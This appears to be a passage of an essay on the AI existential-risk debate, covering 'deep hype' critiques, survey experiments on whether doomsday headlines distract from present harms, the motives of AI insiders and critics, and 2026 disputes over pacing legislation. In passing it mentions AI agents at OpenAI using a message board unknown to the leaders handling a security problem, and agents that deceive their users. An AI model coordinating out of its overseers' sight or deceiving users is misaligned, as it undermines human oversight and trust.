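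Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that fears about AGI can be a form of hype too. Ordinary hype ends when the product arrives and disappoints people. In "deep hype", the promised transformation is so vast and distant that nobody can check it, so money and attention keep coming. The paper classes existential risk among "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow present problems, and argues that such fears help to justify leaving control of AGI to a few people. One example is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers proof of identity and financial services as a remedy for problems that his other company is helping to create by filling the world with AI.

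The Worldcoin example is suggestive, but the paper analyses what people said and doesn't measure the effects of their statements. It also treats Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the investor Marc Andreessen's attacks on any slowdown as serving the same political programme. If both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. The paper also gets the order of events wrong, placing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman testified to the US Senate about AI's dangers, when the letter came out almost two months before.

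Belsunces Gonçalves also quotes Gary Marcus, who told the senators at the same hearing that AGI was not very close and that the media were exaggerating. Critics who share that view often add that warnings attract investors, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted investors, and the resulting race then made people worry. That fits the order of events better. Investors also don't seem to need a warning, as Yann LeCun's company raised a reported $1 billion while he was ridiculing the idea of an AI takeover.

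LeCun thinks the warnings frighten people about something that won't happen, and that the fear could do damage. In an October 2023 post, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation for their own benefit. He wrote that if the "fear-mongering" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he would consider a catastrophe. This objection is more serious than a complaint about needless anxiety because it identifies a specific harm that acting too soon could cause.

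But LeCun may overestimate how much talk of extinction moves people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and communications groups, conclude that such talk hasn't produced lasting public engagement. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the risk relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

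### Whether doomsday stories distract people

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It assumes that concern about future catastrophe competes with concern about present risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

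Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, or how large their impact would be.

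The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the headlines about existential threats. The first result for capability comes from the February study, and the first results for likelihood and impact come from the May study.

| Rating | First result | June result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
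| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to be supported by chance even if none were true.

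The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only result that looks like distraction is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't reappear in the larger June study. Every group in that study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

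Emma Hoes doesn't appear to have wanted this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that her post announcing it dismissed the existential scenarios as "sci-fi doom". But her participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such news would do. The ratings also let people worry more about everything, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to leave something out. The critics' charge was often about institutions, so experiments on newspaper readers can't settle it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

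Institutions would face less of a trade-off if the same measures helped with both kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a public that no longer trusts anything it reads would probably cope badly with a pandemic. Some remedies also overlap. An outside inspector at an AI company can check for both biased decisions and agents that deceive their users, and much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience would help with both kinds of harm. But the overlap is only partial, as the conflict over open models shows.

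### Who gains from a warning

Other insiders besides Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger also seem to believe their own warnings. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has said that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Delays cost an AI company money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

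Whether people are sincere or self-interested doesn't determine whether they are right. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that the bosses of AI companies may be trying to fool the public even though AI really is dangerous. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has less to gain than a chief executive. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity didn't seem unreasonable to him, though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

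The people who offer reassurance have interests too. Stephen Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that the people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. But he co-founded an AI company himself, and he promises readers "the most magical age in human history". He argues that the "doomers" predicted mass unemployment until about 2023 and switched to extinction when it didn't arrive. US unemployment was still only 4.5% in August 2026, which supports him about jobs. But his history is wrong, because Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Omohundro and Bostrom had set out the argument about machines seeking power by 2012. A failed forecast about jobs is also little evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence.

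### The pacing dispute

These arguments about motive now affect legislation. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On November 30 Amodei followed with an outline for a law based on five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments
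- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors by itself
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI

VandeHei and Allen add that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

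Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would give authoritarian states a chance to get ahead, and would delay great benefits. He also believes careful developers can make the risks "very small". In the terms of the worked example, he wants more time to prepare while giving up much less than a pause would. At OpenAI, one team had known about the agents' message board for weeks while the leaders handling the security problem had not. A 90-day wait gives news like that time to reach the people in charge, but only if somebody is looking for it and passes it on.

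David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, especially if they have only one family of models, but that businesses building many small custom models can't. If the requirements cost $10 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

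A law can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because anyone can download and customise them, often with few safeguards left. A broad exemption would also cover those models, and narrowing it would bring back Sacks's objection. Sacks has an interest here as well, since he is a venture capitalist whose firm backs start-ups.

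Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he also says laboratories worried about the pace can slow down without asking for anything in return. The European Union has chosen strict liability too, and its rules take effect on December 9. Liability's one real advantage is that nobody has to forecast when AI will become dangerous. It works well for a faulty medical program whose maker can afford to compensate the patients, but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all if no court survives to award damages. A company that chooses to slow down alone may lose its customers to a faster rival. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

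Other critics accept the case for regulation but don't trust Amodei to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, his company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead.

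Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a draft is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

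Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting rules so heavy that small rivals can't afford to comply, while Hashim suspects it of wanting rules too light to restrict it much. Both would be regulatory capture, but they would call for opposite changes to a bill, and Congress may soon have to choose between those changes. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both houses in January. If Anthropic then supports a law that strictly regulates the largest developers and spares small ones, both suspicions will be much harder to defend.
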